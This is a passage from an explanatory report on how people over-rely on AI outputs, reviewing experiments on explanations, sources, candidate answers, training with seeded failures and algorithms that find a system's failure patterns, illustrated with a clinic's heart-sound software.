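The clinic could still ask physicians to judge first, but a physician who then disagrees with the label needs new evidence, such as an echocardiogram or the opinion of a colleague who has not seen the label.

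Logging first judgements from all its staff can also help a hospital notice when the software becomes less accurate. Suppose physicians judging alone are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the software's. They would disagree with 26% of the software's labels when it was 90% accurate, and with 44% if its accuracy fell to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer.

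### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Developers often add explanations hoping that operators will notice faulty reasoning. But Shi and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) showing that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations immediately were wrong on almost every meal that the AI got wrong.

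Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much work it saves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money participants could earn, and explanations reduced it in some conditions. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. They suggest that earlier experiments may have found no benefit partly because their explanations did not make checking much easier.

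The same reasoning applies to the heart-sound software. If it reports "Abnormal, because the recording contains features associated with turbulent flow", the physician still has to listen to the whole recording to check the answer. A button that plays the two seconds in which the software detected the murmur lets the physician check the claim quickly. The button would not help with a missed murmur, because the software would have no passage to play.

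*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared showing people explanations with showing them links to sources. The 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta gave the wrong answer to half of the questions. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including fluent arguments for the wrong answers, and the sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

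| What participants saw | Catch rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in how often people caught wrong answers.

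Explanations also made participants less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave only an answer, participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. This fell to 28% when Theta added an explanation.

Sources alone produced the highest catch rate. But if an AI is wrong less than about 43% of the time, these figures imply that people would get more answers right with both sources and an explanation, because the higher keep rate would outweigh the lower catch rate. A clinic that cares most about missed errors might still show only the source. Shi and colleagues cite a related fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict.

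Kim and colleagues offered each participant sources on four answers, but 189 of the 308 participants opened none of them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who were offered sources but did not open any. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. Opening a source roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes.

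The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant links could do harm. A link to a 40-page patient file is much less useful than a link to the line that gives the echocardiogram's date.

Contradictions in an explanation can also help operators notice a wrong answer. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, participants caught 30.3% of the errors, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so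 those three questions may also have been easier.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. But as with shaded words, physicians might take the absence of a highlight as reassurance, and people already caught the fewest errors when the explanation was consistent. A clinic should also be wary of using a second AI system to tidy up the first one's prose, because that might remove a contradiction and leave the wrong answer.

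| Material | Makes checking cheaper when | Only persuades when |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | It contains something the operator can verify quickly, such as two figures or a two-second clip | It argues fluently for the answer, but checking it takes as long as solving the problem |
| Source | The link opens the relevant passage and the operator reads it | The operator treats the link itself as proof |
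| Visible contradiction | Both statements are on the screen and the operator understands them | Operators take a consistent answer to be a correct one |

### Offering several answers or dividing the task

An operator who sees only one answer may struggle to think of another. Showing several candidate answers could help, and so could dividing a hard question into smaller ones. Shi and colleagues tested both ideas on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems. They recruited 416 raters online, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether a robot's plan was unsafe or whether an AI had lied, while others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. At least three people rated each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's.

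In the first method, Claude Sonnet produced its three most likely answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose the final answer. Because people tend to defer to the first or most confident suggestion, the researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence.

The second method is called iterative subtask delegation, and it used Gemini:

1. The model states the overall goal and divides the question into subtasks.
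2. It answers each subtask several times and uses the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which the rater can edit. The rater answers the remaining subtasks.
4. The model either divides unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response, which the rater reviews.

The results below compare the raters with the same model working alone. They treat the model's answer as the output a rater should reject if it is wrong and keep if it is right, although unassisted raters never saw it.

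| Questions | No help | Three candidates (Sonnet) | No help | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% right | 61.7% right | 62.5% right | 64.5% right |
| Model wrong (catch rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Model right (keep rate) | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |

With both methods, the catch rate fell by around two-fifths, but higher keep rates offset this loss, so overall accuracy barely changed. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet alone answered incorrectly, unassisted groups got about 500 right, and groups who saw three candidate answers got about 280 right.

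The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. Three candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The model that wrote those candidates could not search the web, but the version of Sonnet used for comparison could. On unsafe detailed plans, unassisted groups were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with three candidates and 84.9% with subtasks.

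Having the right answer on the screen often did not help raters. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about AI deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two AI replies a person had preferred. Shuffling the candidates had not solved the problem, perhaps because the rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing.

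Raters often had few subtasks left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. Raters therefore mostly reviewed the model's work, although the method was meant to draw on human judgement.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the methods may not have caused the whole difference. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that participants were assigned at random. Each method used only one model, so we cannot separate the method's effect from the model's. Most of the instructions they inspected did not say whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did. If unassisted raters searched more, some of their advantage came from better evidence.

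In the May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, showing people two candidate answers also helped mainly when the model was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points in those cases and by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The catch rate did not fall, unlike in the later study.

Xu and colleagues report that candidate answers helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people used a wrong candidate as a shortcut. They also tended to settle on the first candidate and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

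In their detailed figures, accuracy was 26.3% with subtasks and 28.4% without help, although their summary says that subtasks also improved accuracy. Subtasks raised accuracy by about 18 points both on finding facts and on answering questions about long texts, but accuracy fell to zero on three sets of questions about deception. For these, GPT-5-mini had divided the conversations by topic, producing subtasks about gardening advice, for instance. None of the subtasks covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer all of them correctly without addressing the real question.

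Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall goal. More simply, a clinic can write the subtasks itself. For a summary of a child's notes, the subtasks might be to check that each date matches a report, that each dose matches a prescription, and that no abnormal result is left out. The last one matters because a physician who checks only the statements in a summary will not notice what is missing.

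### How people say they check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. They asked those who knew of generative AI whether, why and how they checked its results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes (13% said always), and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

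These figures probably overstate how often people check. In the experiment with Theta, 61% of participants never opened a source, although each source was one click away. The two groups' different tasks may explain some of the gap, but people may also remember or report checking more often than they do.

A quarter of the 890 said they compared AI results with other sources, mostly through search engines and websites. Some opened the sources the AI listed, asked a knowledgeable person or tried another AI tool. Others relied on reading the result for anything odd.

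About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Such checks catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones, such as the invented football match in Birmingham. Kelley and colleagues also raise concerns about errors that people cannot easily spot.

Some people didn't check because the task was unimportant, which is often reasonable. Others checked at first but stopped after seeing enough right answers. One wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". That objection is partly valid at work too, because if checking a draft takes longer than writing it, using AI saves the employer nothing and staff will be tempted to skip the check.

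People responded better to instructions to verify results than to reminders that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to verify results quickly. An employer can explain how more precisely than the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can, because the employer knows which records its staff can open and which decisions they have to make.

### Choosing a check

Before choosing a check, an operator can ask whether its result would be different if the output were wrong. If it wouldn't, the check provides no evidence. For example, if the software has missed a murmur, its explanation will probably still support "normal", but listening again might reveal the murmur, and an echocardiogram would probably show its cause.

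A check should therefore not share the output's sources of error. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlapped, using a correlation that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when two judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. If two judges are each wrong on a share *e* of yes-or-no questions and their errors have correlation *φ*, the second will repeat a share *e* + *φ*(1 − *e*) of the first judge's errors.

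| Second opinion, if both judges are wrong 10% of the time | Errors repeated | Errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another model (correlation 0.60) | 64% | 36% |
| A person (correlation 0.41) | 47% | 53% |
| A fully independent judge (correlation 0) | 10% | 90% |

How often two models make the same mistakes will differ by task, so a clinic should measure this for its own tasks. But a second model that agrees with the first is less reassuring than its accuracy suggests. A person who has seen the AI's answer may also judge less independently. To get a useful second opinion, the physician should send a colleague the recording and ask what they hear, without mentioning the AI's label.

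Asking more than one colleague can help if they judge separately. When Xu and colleagues took the majority answer of up to three unassisted people, accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 43.5% for individuals. A group discussion might lose some of this benefit if the first person to speak influences the others.

Time matters as well. If a check takes *t* minutes, a share *e* of the outputs are wrong and the check exposes a share *c* of those errors, each error found costs *t*/(*e* × *c*) minutes. Suppose 14% of the clinic's flagged labels are wrong, and that the checks perform as follows:

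| Check on a flagged label | Minutes | Wrong labels exposed | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the software's explanation | 0.5 | 5% | 71 |
| Listen again | 2 | 50% | 29 |
| Ask a colleague who has not seen the label | 10 | 60% | 119 |
| Order an echocardiogram | 40 | 95% | 301 |

Reading the explanation is the quickest check, but it takes more than twice as much time per error found as listening again. The echocardiogram takes the most time but finds errors that the other checks miss, so the clinic could use it when the physician hears something or remains unsure. The same calculation shows why flags matter. In the earlier example, fewer than 1 in 200 unflagged labels were wrong, so listening again to all of them would take about 15 hours per error found.

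A clinic can turn this into a short rule for its staff:

1. **If a record settles the question, open it.** The date of a child's last echocardiogram is in the report, so asking a colleague or another chatbot would be slower or less reliable.
2. **If no record settles it, test the answer.** A pharmacist can recalculate a dose from the child's weight, and a programmer can run code on a case designed to make it fail. For a doubtful heart sound, the test is an echocardiogram, usually after a second listen.
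3. **If no practical test exists, ask someone who has not seen the output.** Give them the original material and the question. Choose someone with the relevant skill, since an independent guess is still a guess.
4. **Use another AI model to find reasons for doubt, not to confirm an answer.** If two models disagree, at least one is wrong and the operator should look further. If they agree, the operator still needs a record, a test or a person when the stakes are high.

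The order can change when a source is unreliable. A record may contain an old mistake, and an AI summary pasted into the file is not an independent record. If the assistant takes "March 2024" from such a summary, a physician who opens the summary will find the same date and may feel reassured.

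## Training operators on real failures

A rule such as "open the record first" helps only if physicians still follow it after the software has been right a hundred times in a row. The easiest way to prepare them is to tell them during onboarding that the software makes mistakes. A clinic could also let them practise with software that fails, so that they accept a wrong output or overlook a problem and then discover their mistake. Researchers have compared these two approaches directly, mostly in simulated control rooms.

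### A warning compared with a missed alarm

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, asked engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The title uses "misuse" in its older sense of overreliance. The system controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions by itself, but sometimes a valve leaked or a sensor broke. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the alarms and diagnoses by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which stayed visible for 10 seconds at a time. They also had two side tasks, so checking competed with other work.

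All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned them all that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly for half the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for the rest. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

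The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It raised no alarm for faults 10 and 13, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for fault 14. The researchers analysed data from 23 students, after excluding one who did not follow the procedure.

| Event in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked fault 10 (no alarm) | 80% | 18.2% |
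| Overlooked fault 13 (no alarm) | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis of fault 14 | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for fault 10. Students who had experienced missed alarms in practice also checked more during quiet periods, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. By fault 13 the difference between the groups had almost disappeared, probably because the warned students had learned from fault 10. In a clinic, physicians would learn that lesson from a mistake with a real patient, but practice lets them make the mistake on a recording that no longer affects anyone's care.

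The groups were small. The percentages for fault 10 correspond to about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The experiment also had no unwarned group, so it could not measure whether warnings help. They may do some good, even though they were clearly not enough here.

Experiencing missed alarms did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of the students followed it (a commission error), in almost equal numbers in both groups. By then, even the warned students had seen the aid miss two faults during the test, yet most of them still accepted its diagnosis of the next one. They seem to have learned that the alarm was unreliable but drawn no conclusion about the diagnoses. Students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had earlier checked 89% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who followed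 it.

This separation keeps one bad alarm from making operators distrust everything the aid produces, which would lower their keep rate. But it also means that practising with one type of failure leaves operators unprepared for the others. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each automated function and the ways it can fail. With the heart-sound software, for example, a physician who has practised with noisy recordings that triggered no noise warning may still believe a false "normal".

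### Practising with wrong diagnoses

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper ran the companion experiment in 2006. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, the aid gave some students false diagnoses during training, while a control group heard only that failures might occur. The students given false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when the aid reported no fault. Although the second result came from an exploratory analysis, it fits the 2008 experiment, which found the reverse pattern.

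A larger experiment tested whether the extra checking prevents commission errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 engineering students a newer version of the simulation, in which the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. According to an earlier account by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation* (2010), the researchers told all the students that the aid was imperfect and warned them always to cross-check its diagnosis. Half the students then received a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. Every student received a false diagnosis later, after 5 or 20 correct ones.

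| Correct diagnoses before the final, false one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure therefore seems to have cut commission errors by about three-quarters, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 to 29 percentage points. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others checked 92.0%. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but checking stayed high. Physicians who tell a clinic's survey that they trust the software again may therefore still be checking it.

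Looking at the right evidence did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked, four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the screen had shown it to be much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In their first experiment, only the students who caught a false diagnosis had slowed down over readings that did not fit it. Practice should therefore require operators to state what a check showed before they learn the answer, because a record that they pressed the replay button is weak evidence that they noticed what the replay showed.

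### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, even though Manzey also co-authored the experiments. The review concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

Much of the conflict disappears if "prevented" means "eliminated", because training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Even after meeting failures in practice, 18% of the students in the 2008 experiment missed a fault that triggered no alarm, and two of the 44 students in the later experiment followed a false diagnosis. The claim about instructions fits the data well, since the students who made the most errors had been explicitly told to cross-check. "Simple practice" can also mean more hours with an aid that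 works, which gives operators little reason to check.

The experiments do not show whether the benefit lasts. In both, students experienced the failure and took the test in the same session, at most a couple of hours apart. They had also just learned the simulation, whereas a physician may use the same software for years. On a strict reading of the review, one could argue that the effect would fade over months of correct labels, and no result described here rules that out. However, failure exposure helped even though side tasks competed for the students' attention, which is the condition under which the review found complacency.

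The order in which operators see correct and wrong outputs may matter too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research shows that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour, and the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. If early interactions have this effect, it would be a poor idea to show physicians only easy, correct labels in their first week with the heart-sound software.

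### Physicians who had taken an AI course

General teaching about AI is closer to warning operators about failures than to exposing them to failures. The best-known test of physicians with such teaching is a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants, recruited from medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual resources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model now several generations old. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

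Three reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given flawed recommendations also got the leading diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage points. These figures cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If they did no harm on the other three, reasoning scores on the cases with errors were about 28 points lower.

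Wrong information from any source may have this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a senior colleague will probably also diagnose worse than one who reads a correct note, and nobody would call that automation bias. Both groups in the trial received advice from the same AI, and no group received the same errors from a person, so the trial measured the harm done by wrong advice but not how much of that harm came from the advice being automated.

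In an experiment with students, described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people adopted an AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's answer 65% of the time. This suggests that the source of advice can matter, but the human advisors were other participants, who may have argued less well. To rule out that explanation for physicians, researchers would need to show them identical recommendations under two labels, "ChatGPT" and "a colleague".

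The trial also provides little evidence about the effect of training, although people often cite it to argue that training fails. Every physician had taken the course, so we can't tell whether the flawed recommendations would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by the same 14 points or by more, such as 25. The result does show that physicians were still vulnerable after a course of this kind. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to different courses, including one that exposes them to failures, and then give them all the same mixture of good and bad advice.

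### When operators learn from feedback

Exposing operators to failures works only if they discover that the failures happened. In the life-support experiments, students learned this from the experimenter or from a repair that did not work. Much office and clinical work provides no such signal.

Jones and colleagues tested how much the signal matters. They asked psychology students 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then had each student discuss five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, a model since withdrawn. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. With each student, it argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. In the third and largest of the four experiments, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and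 the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and even students whose assistant had been wrong every time did not become more suspicious of it. In the first two experiments, the assistant was highly persuasive from the start, before it had earned people's trust, and became less persuasive only when feedback exposed its errors.

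Feedback did not fully protect them either. After it had exposed errors in all four of the assistant's earlier answers, a fifth of the students still gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. The 67% is more worrying for a clinic, because the students who were easiest to mislead had watched the assistant be right four times. Physicians using good software would see a similar run of correct answers, so feedback from ordinary work would mostly teach them to rely on it, and practice sessions need to include failures as well as feedback.

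Operators also need feedback that they can easily connect to the output. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues described earlier, physicians saw at once whether each patient recovered, yet they kept treating patients according to meaningless AI labels. In the second experiment, where the drug did nothing, they treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. After 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

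Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues read the correct answer straight after the assistant had argued for another one. Physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues could not tell from a patient's recovery whether the patient's label was right. To discover that the labels were meaningless, they had to compare from memory the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients with each label. The physicians may also have had good reasons to defer to the labels. Vinas and colleagues point out that medical training encourages physicians to treat established classifications as authoritative, and that participants had no reason to think this one was experimental. They suggest that calling it experimental might have made physicians take the outcomes more seriously, but they did not test this.

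In that first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the treatment. With only 105 participants, the experiment could have missed an effect. Still, the result gives a clinic one more reason to doubt that a talk meant to make staff more sceptical would change what they do.

### How many failures to show

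A training session filled with failures could make physicians avoid the software or reject correct labels. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's willingness to use a tool changes with the errors they see. In the study, 577 US adults each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, predicting before each attempt whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

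The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates in the demonstration, bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents would have maximised participants' earnings. The bids fell as errors increased, but by only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their ability to make it succeed, which would lower all the bids.

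The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that a trainer can include errors on easy recordings in a practice session without driving physicians away from the software. However, the experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool, not whether they caught its errors.

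A trainer therefore has to measure both the share of wrong outputs that operators reject (the catch rate) and the share of correct outputs that they accept (the keep rate), as Peh and colleagues recommend for any test of how people use AI. Suppose practice makes a physician so suspicious that they reject all 8 wrong labels in the session but also 12 of the 32 correct ones. At the same rates, in a clinic where 5% of labels are wrong, the physician would catch all 50 errors in 1,000 labels but also reject about 356 of the 950 correct labels.

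### A practice session for the clinic

Similar ideas are entering professional education. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a proposal for engineering courses, recommends "engineered failure encounters" to counter overreliance, but states that nobody has yet demonstrated their effect in its programme. Nobody has tested the plan below as a whole either, although its parts follow from the experiments.

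The session uses 40 old recordings for which the clinic has an echocardiogram. Where possible, the failures should be ones the software really made, because invented errors may be easier to hear and could teach physicians to listen for the wrong thing.

| Recordings | Number | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some on easy hearts and some on difficult ones | 32 | Keep the label |
| "Normal" for a child with a soft murmur | 2 | Reject the label and order an echocardiogram |
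| "Abnormal" for a healthy child | 2 | Reject the label |
| Too noisy to analyse, but with no noise warning | 2 | Record again |
| A patient or stethoscope outside the tested range, with an ordinary label | 2 | Disregard the label |

The types of failure used in training come from the clinic's hazard list, with at least one for each thing the software does. Nobody knows how finely operators distinguish between types, so practice with false "normal" labels may not carry over to false "abnormal" ones, and the table includes both. Algorithms can also help choose which cases to teach.

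With two failures of each type, the physician can learn from the first and apply the lesson to the second. In the 2008 experiment, 80% of the warned students missed their first fault without an alarm, and 22% missed their second. Eight failures in 40 is also the rate that Bahner and colleagues used in practice. One failure should come within the first few recordings, before the physician gets used to accepting labels, and the rest should follow at irregular intervals.

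For each recording, the physician decides what to do with the label and briefly notes what they heard. The trainer then reveals the echocardiogram result and says whether the label was right. If the physician accepted a wrong label, the trainer replays the passage containing the murmur and compares it with the physician's note. This comparison shows whether the physician did not listen, listened without noticing the murmur, or heard it and dismissed it. A physician who did not listen may need more time per patient, while one who cannot hear the murmur needs teaching in how to listen to the heart.

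At two minutes for each recording and half a minute for feedback, the session takes 100 minutes, which the clinic could split over two days. At the end, the trainer gives the physician their catch and keep rates. The trainer also explains that one label in five was wrong in the training session, compared with about one in twenty at work, because physicians may otherwise expect the higher error rate in the clinic. The scores are for teaching and are too rough to certify anyone, because a physician who catches 6 of 8 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

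**Refreshers.** When the developer updates the model, the clinic should run all 40 recordings through the new version before anyone uses it. The new version will probably no longer make some of the old errors, and a physician who has practised rejecting those labels might now reject correct ones. The clinic replaces those old errors with ones the new version makes, and gives each physician a short session of about ten recordings, including the new failures. If the update adds a function, such as grading the loudness of a murmur, the session needs failures of that function too.

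The clinic can only guess how often to repeat the session when the software has not changed, because these experiments tested people at most a couple of hours after practice. It could measure how well the training lasts by testing physicians again after three months. If 20 physicians each judge ten new recordings, four of them wrongly labeled, the clinic has 80 chances to see whether the catch rate has fallen since the first session. Seeded errors in live work could provide the same evidence more continuously.

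## Finding a system's failure patterns and teaching them

The practice session uses failures from the clinic's hazard list, so it covers only problems that somebody has already thought of. A clinic with a few thousand past recordings and their echocardiogram results can also search that data for groups of patients for whom the software is wrong unusually often, and teach physicians to recognise those groups.

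Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide this work into four stages:

1. Run the system on cases with known answers, and sort the cases by whether it was right.
2. Find groups of cases on which it often fails, and describe each group in words.
3. Turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the chatbot for problems with fractions", and have operators practise applying it.
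4. Test what the operators have learned.

User complaints are a poor source of cases for the first stage. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. If the clinic searched only the labels that physicians had complained about, it would mostly find errors they already notice, so it needs a random sample of recordings, each with an echocardiogram.

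### Coverage and error ratio

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the system's errors and the system is often wrong on the cases that fit it. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties as follows:

coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A pattern fits 90 of the cases, of which 40 are wrong and 50 right. Its coverage is 40/200, or 20%, and its error ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. The error ratio is easy to misread as an error rate, which here would be 40/90, or 44%. Stringham and colleagues treated a ratio of 0.5, or one wrong output in three, as high enough to teach. They add that in medicine a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong in four, might be enough.

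A pattern needs to cover many errors and have a high error ratio. "Difficult cases" might cover most of the errors, but it would also fit so many correct outputs that operators could not act on it. A very narrow pattern might have a high error ratio but cover only three errors.

Even when operators learn a true lesson perfectly, overall accuracy may barely change. With the numbers above, operators who rejected every output that fits the pattern and accepted all the others would have a catch rate of 20%, equal to the coverage, and a keep rate of 750/800, or 94%. If they then worked out the 90 rejected cases themselves and got 70% right, they would have 63 right answers instead of the system's 50, and accuracy over all 1,000 cases would rise from 80% to 81.3%. If they got only half right, it would fall to 79.5%.

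### How IntegrAI searches for patterns

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) were the first to carry out all four stages, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm, IntegrAI, looks for groups of cases where people should change how much they rely on the AI, because a lesson about a weakness adds nothing if people already ignore the AI there. IntegrAI can also find groups where people should rely on the AI more.

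The search therefore needs data about people as well as about the AI. In the main experiment, the task was to say whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. Twenty-five participants first judged photographs alone and then with the AI. This gave the researchers human data on 400 photographs, from which they predicted how people would respond to the rest. IntegrAI then worked in five steps:

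1. It embedded the photographs, which means that a neural network turned each one into a list of numbers, with similar photographs getting similar numbers. The network also handles text, so the sentence "a highway at night" lands near photographs of highways at night.
2. It searched for a region, a neighbourhood around some central point *c*. A case with embedding *e* belongs to the region if ‖*w* ∘ (*e* − *c*)‖ < *γ*, where *γ* is the radius and the weights *w* set how much each number counts. (The list *e* also includes the AI's answer.) For each region, the algorithm considered two recommendations, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore it". It adjusted *c*, *w* and *γ* to maximise the number of mistakes people would avoid by following the recommendation instead of their present habits.
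3. It enforced limits. A tiny region is not worth remembering, and a huge one is hard to describe. In one set of tests, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same recommendation had to be best for at least 80% of them. Each region also had to prevent a minimum number of mistakes beyond those that earlier regions prevented.
4. It gave a language model captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside, and prompted it for a short description that told them apart.
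5. It looked for counterexamples: the case outside the region that best matched the description, and the case inside that matched it worst. The language model then rewrote the description with these added, and the cycle repeated.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the last step with a region of empty highways at night. The captions mentioned cars only when there were some, so the first description covered the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic. After a counterexample showing a busy city street at night, the final description specified an uncongested highway. In another test, the algorithm described photographs that all contained an apple. It produced "fruit" without any outside examples and "apple" with them.

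### The human-AI card and the lessons

Participants first tried the task alone and then read a *human-AI card*, a short summary of the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data and objective, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the kinds of cases on which the AI does unusually well or badly. The traffic-light card listed an average accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy by type of photograph, which was 90% for those with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 86% for those with none.

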